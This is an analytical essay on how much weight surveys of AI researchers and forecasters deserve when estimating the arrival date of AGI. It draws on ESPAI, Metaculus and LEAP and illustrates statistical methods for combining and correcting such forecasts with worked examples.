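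Forecasts that swing back and forth are another warning sign, because the forecasters are probably overreacting to news. On Metaculus, the forecast date for an easier version of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3. It then rose by about 15 years without any obvious cause and dropped again in 2022.

### From one year to several decades

A good record on short-term questions supports a long-term forecast only if both need the same knowledge. Forecasters can predict a benchmark score a year ahead by extending the trend in past scores, but they have no such trend for HLMI and must also decide which scores matter.

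The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* sets respondents' good 2025 benchmark forecasts beside their median HLMI date of 2030, but calls it naive to trust the date because the benchmark forecasts were good. In Epoch AI's figures, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later, and the small difference was well within chance. We therefore can't use the result to decide which group to believe about HLMI. Some people expect HLMI late because they expect slow progress on benchmarks. Others expect fast progress but think that high scores matter less than they seem to, and benchmark results won't settle whether they are right.

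The same difficulty applies to superforecasters, who earned their title on short-run questions. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports on a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and experts forecast when a single AI system would pass a set of demanding tests, including a two-hour conversation in which a judge tries to tell it from a person. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. The question is still unresolved, so choosing between these dates means weighing short-run forecasting records against knowledge of the subject.

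In the 2016 ESPAI survey, respondents dated 28 of the 32 milestones to 2026 or earlier and the other four to later years. In the 2022 survey, the dates for 27 of the 28 nearer milestones were one to eight years later, while the dates for all four distant ones were earlier, three of them by more than a decade.

| Milestone | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2066 | 2037 |
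| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 |
| Write a New York Times best-seller | 2046 | 2032 |
| Translate a newly discovered language from one bilingual text | 2036 | 2032 |

The 2016 survey was roughly right about the milestones that came due within seven years, but the next survey, in 2022, gave different dates for the distant ones. If the 2022 respondents were closer to the truth, the 2016 respondents were off by up to 29 years on single, well-defined skills. The 2016 forecast for HLMI, which covers every skill at once, was in the same distant range.

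The arrival date of AGI also depends on the hardest task, so to forecast it well, researchers have to know which tasks AI will master last. ESPAI's record is weakest on this point, since AI still had not mastered in 2023 a task that researchers in both the 2016 and 2022 surveys expected to be among the very first.

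## How much weight a survey result deserves

Most people who read about a timeline survey already have some idea of when AGI will arrive. How much the survey should change their estimate depends on how its likely error compares with their own. We can treat the survey's date as one measurement from an instrument that is often off by many years.

Suppose a reader's own estimate for HLMI is 2035, with a standard deviation of 8 years, and the reader then learns that the latest ESPAI date is 2042. If both errors follow bell curves and are unrelated, the best combined estimate is

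combined date = own date + w × (survey date − own date)

w = own variance / (own variance + survey variance)

The reader's own variance is 8², or 64. Suppose the reader counts only the survey's sampling error, which comes from who happened to reply and is about 1 year. The weight w is then 64/65, and the combined date is 2041.9. The reader has practically given up the original estimate. The combined standard deviation is only 1 year, so the reader is nearly certain that HLMI will arrive between 2039 and 2045, which is more certainty than a questionnaire can justify.

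A correlation of 0.3 between respondents' errors would add a shared error of 16 years. The survey's variance would then rise to 257, its weight w would fall to 0.20, and the reader's estimate would be about 2036.

| Shared error in the survey | Weight on the survey | Combined date | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 2041.9 | 1.0 years |
| 5 years | 71% | 2040.0 | 4.3 years |
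| 10 years | 39% | 2037.7 | 6.3 years |
| 16 years | 20% | 2036.4 | 7.2 years |
| 30 years | 7% | 2035.5 | 7.7 years |

Nobody has measured the shared error, and a standard deviation of 16 years may be too low. The 2023 curve for HLMI gave a 20% chance of arrival by 2031 and a 20% chance after 2110, so its middle 60% covered 79 years. The middle 60% of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 16 years covers about 27 years.

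The same formula shouldn't be used with the survey's other date, 2098 for FAOL, where it would give a combined date of about 2048. The reader's estimate and the survey's are 63 years apart, and if the stated errors were right, a gap that large would occur about once in 2,000 cases. More likely, one of the errors is larger than assumed, or the reader and the respondents have different events in mind.

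### Skewed estimates and double counting

A bell curve is convenient but wrong for arrival dates. One centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of 8 years gives a 13% chance that HLMI arrived before 2026. Real estimates start at a fixed date and have a long tail of late dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, for example, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He takes 7 years to go from 25% to 50% and 11 years to go from 50% to 75%. He leaves some probability for dates after 2045 partly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything".

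One remedy is to work with the logarithm of the wait, which measures errors as factors instead of years. Counting from 2026, the reader expects to wait 9 years, and the survey's date is 16 years away. If the reader's typical error is a factor of two and the survey's is a factor of three, the survey gets a weight of 28% and the combined wait is 10.6 years, or until about 2037. This is close to the earlier answer, but it puts no probability on dates before 2026.

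Double counting is harder to fix. The formula assumes that the reader's error has nothing to do with the survey's, and that is rarely true of someone who follows AI. If the reader chose 2035 after reading the same papers and seeing the same demonstrations as the respondents, the two estimates share some of their errors. With a correlation r between the errors, and standard deviations a for the reader and b for the survey, the best weight on the survey becomes

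w = (a² − rab) / (a² + b² − 2rab)

With a = 8 and b = 16, a correlation of 0.25 reduces the weight from 20% to 12.5%, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces it to zero. At zero, the survey contains nothing useful that the reader hasn't already counted, however many people answered it. Someone who took 2035 from an earlier survey and adjusted it has even less reason to count the new date as fresh evidence.

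### Correcting for age

The newest ESPAI answers, from December 2024, were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, as Portfolio notes. A reader who wants to know what the respondents would say now has to allow for the age of their answers.

First, HLMI didn't arrive in the meantime, which moves the 50% date later, as with the 2016 forecast. If the respondents gave HLMI a 5% chance of arriving by September 2026, the new 50% date is when the old curve reaches 52.5%. That is about two years later if the curve rises a little over one percentage point a year.

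The second correction is for news, and past revisions are a poor guide to its size. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period AI Impacts calls "eventful". At that rate, another 21 months would move the date almost 20 years earlier, to before the respondents filled in the form. In the next fourteen months the date moved 5 years earlier, a rate that gives about 2034 or 2035. The average rate since 2016 gives 2038, and the rate between 2016 and 2022 leaves the date at 2042.

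Forecasts that other people updated during the same period are a better guide, but they didn't all move the same way. On Metaculus, the 50% date for AGI was 2033 in February 2026, up from 2031 a year earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its timelines "got slightly shorter". In November it published another update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, which Pistillo and colleagues cite.

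A reasonable correction might therefore move the survey's date of 2042 a few years earlier and add some uncertainty. This hardly matters for the reader who started at 2035. If the survey's date becomes 2038 and the reader adds 5 years of error because the survey is old, the combined date is 2035.6 instead of 2036.4. The correction matters much more to someone who has no estimate of their own and adopts the survey's.

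### Doing better than equal weights

ESPAI counts every respondent equally. If some are better forecasters than others, giving their answers more weight could improve the result.

The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for risk analysis. Alongside the real questions, experts answer test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5%, 50% and 95% point. If those points are well calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest point, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest.

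The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss those shares by at least as much. Suppose there are 20 test questions. An expert gets a perfect score of 1 if the four ranges contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values. An overconfident expert whose ranges contain 5 each gets about 1/7,000. The model calculates each expert's weight by multiplying this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are. Narrow ranges raise the weight only a little, so the overconfident expert has almost no influence.

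Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when scored on the same questions used to set the weights. That comparison unfairly favors performance weights, so Colson and Cooke also set the weights on 80% of the test questions and scored the result on the rest. Performance weights then did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Their advantage came from narrower ranges, and their calibration on the held-back questions was somewhat worse than that of equal weights.

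Forecasters can be weighted by their accuracy on test questions, but for AGI timelines it is hard to find questions that measure the right skill. Benchmark scores a year ahead would be easy to grade, but in Epoch AI's survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) early predicted those scores about as well as people who expected it late. Weighting by accuracy on those scores would therefore barely change the combined HLMI date. Weighting also can't remove an error that the best forecasters share with everyone else.

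Another method, called extremising, pushes an averaged probability away from 50%. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their probability to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Their average is 70%. But someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, or 84%. Extremising makes up for this by raising the average odds to a power a:

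new odds = (p / (1 − p))ᵃ

In this example, *a* should be 2. If both people had found the same piece of evidence, *a* should be 1, which leaves the average unchanged.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why moving averaged forecasts closer to 0% or 100% tends to make them more accurate. Each forecaster stays nearer the middle to allow for what they don't know, though others in the group may know it. Random errors also pull averages towards the middle, because someone whose true estimate is 97% can err much further down than up.

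Extremising ESPAI's 2023 curve for HLMI with a = 2 would leave the 50% date at 2047 but move the 20% date from 2031 to about 2038. A planner who worries about early arrival would want a strong reason for that change. Forecasters can estimate a from many questions with known outcomes, but no such set of questions exists for HLMI. AI researchers also rely on much of the same evidence, so the right value of a is probably not far above 1. If they share a large error, a should be below 1, which would make the forecast less confident.

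### A panel that gives its reasons

The Forecasting Research Institute uses its panel, LEAP, to try to improve the forecasts themselves by questioning the same people repeatedly, asking mostly questions that can be graded later, and collecting explanations. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel has 339 experts, made up of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The organisers sought out prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, whereas ESPAI invites everyone who has published at certain venues. Twenty of the industry members work at five leading AI companies, whose staff ESPAI probably underrepresents.

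About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The others did very well on a public forecasting site.

LEAP has sent out a questionnaire roughly every month since June 2025. In the first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each, about three times as long as ESPAI takes. Each wave has a theme, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports the results. The fourth wave (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*) covered AI research because some experts think that AI that improves AI could cause an explosion in capabilities. The ninth (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*) covered catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on AI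 models.

Asking the same people again shows whether individuals have changed their minds. ESPAI can't do this well because most of its respondents are different each time. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked again how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that places electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants changed their answers by no more than one point.

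In the first three waves, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, though superforecasters expected slightly less progress. Their agreement is mildly reassuring because the two groups have different skills. But they read the same news and see the same background figures in the questionnaire. One question gave 2% as the share of US work hours that generative AI assisted in 2024. The economists who had produced that figure later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The experts' median forecast of 18% by 2030 was therefore ninefold growth from the figure they saw, but only about fourfold growth from the revised one. Anyone in either group who made a forecast by multiplying the 2% figure made the same error.

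Written reasons can reveal problems that dates alone would hide. The Cybernews poll of October 2026 included only one simple question about reasons, whether AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 52.4% said yes, according to Playtech. Yet 66% of the same researchers thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Since the two shares add to 118%, at least 18% of respondents must have given both answers. Some of them may expect a breakthrough very soon, and those who think AGI already exists may have misread one of the questions. LEAP asks for an explanation with each forecast, and experts write an average of 92 words, so a reader can often tell whether an expert expects a breakthrough soon or misread a question.

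LEAP has also had trouble with wording. For example, it reported forecasts of how the panel would vote as if they were probabilities. But many of its questions resolve within a few years, so it will have a record that can be checked.

### Why "AGI in 2050" is wrong

In its survey wave from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It then asked what year they expected this to happen, if it happened.

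Under the definition, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It can cost at most five times as much as a person.

Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that the panel will agree this century that AGI has arrived. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts' probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Reporting their answers as "experts expect AGI in 2050" would leave out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree on AGI this century.

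| By the end of | Probability if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which happens around 2057 if we draw a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures. So "AGI in 2050" is about seven years too early as the date by which AGI has an even chance of arriving.

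These figures are approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't give the median of the products. Suppose three experts give 90%, 80% and 40% for agreement before 2100, and 90%, 20% and 50% for agreement by 2050 if it comes at all. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own probabilities for agreement by 2050 are 81%, 16% and 20%, with a median of 20%. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

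The missing 20% includes the chance that AGI never arrives, the chance that it arrives after 2100, and the chance that it exists but most panelists deny it.

### What people think surveys are good for

Grace defends surveys in the AI Impacts FAQ by arguing that every policy on AI is a bet on the future, whether or not anyone writes the forecast down. A government that decides to regulate AI slowly, for example, has implicitly guessed that there is time. She would prefer a trustworthy quantitative model, but without one she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess.

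*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review published by the research organisation RAND, gives more attention to the limits of these forecasts. No AGI forecasts have resolved yet, so nobody's calibration can be checked against them, and changes in definition or wording can move the dates by decades. The review still treats it as a meaningful signal that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. That signal is weaker if the people behind these methods are reacting to the same news and to one another.

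RAND advises planners to use forecasts to choose scenarios worth preparing for, and to stop debating precise probabilities. It also advises them to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider. The review suggests two: AI completing, without help, software projects that take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. A plan built around such events depends much less on whether the survey's date is right.

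80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, compares five groups: company leaders, AI researchers, Metaculus forecasters and two sets of superforecasters. The groups gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by dates ranging from 2026 to 2047, although they made their forecasts in different years and used different definitions of AGI. Each group has a weakness. Company leaders see new systems first but have money at stake, while researchers know the technology but have no particular skill in forecasting. 80,000 Hours concludes that expert opinion cannot rule AGI before 2030 in or out.

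It also argues by analogy that if 30% of experts said your aeroplane was going to explode and 70% said it wasn't, you shouldn't ignore the danger just because the experts disagree. This is right about aeroplanes partly because you lose so little by staying on the ground. The analogy also assumes that the 30% know something about this particular aeroplane. If they said the same about every flight, you would learn nothing from their warning.

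The three positions are compatible. Grace doesn't claim the dates are accurate, and neither RAND nor 80,000 Hours thinks decision-makers can do without forecasts. They differ mainly in what they would do with a weak forecast. For many decisions, a weak forecast is enough. If preparing for early AGI takes 1 unit of resources and would save 20 units if AGI came by 2039, preparing is worthwhile at any probability above 5%. LEAP's experts give about 20%, and ESPAI's 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 20% chance by 2031. Preparing would still be worthwhile if both figures were twice too high. The surveys aren't accurate enough to settle a decision that only makes sense above 30%.

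The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a survey in a similarly limited way. It cites the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts of AI progress in mathematics, then warns that experts disagree about whether AI's skills in mathematics and programming will extend to other areas.

Some uses of a survey don't require its forecasts to be accurate, such as refuting a claim that AI researchers agree about AGI. In 2023, about 15% of respondents who gave probabilities put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 75% or more, and about the same share put it at 4% or less. If those shares held for everyone who replied, each group would include roughly 400 researchers.

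The two extreme groups exist regardless of non-response bias. If every researcher who ignored the invitation held a moderate view, each group would still make up about 2% of those the emails reached. The survey therefore shows, with very weak assumptions, that some serious researchers expect AGI soon and some don't. A claim about what most researchers think needs much stronger assumptions, because 85% of those reached didn't answer.
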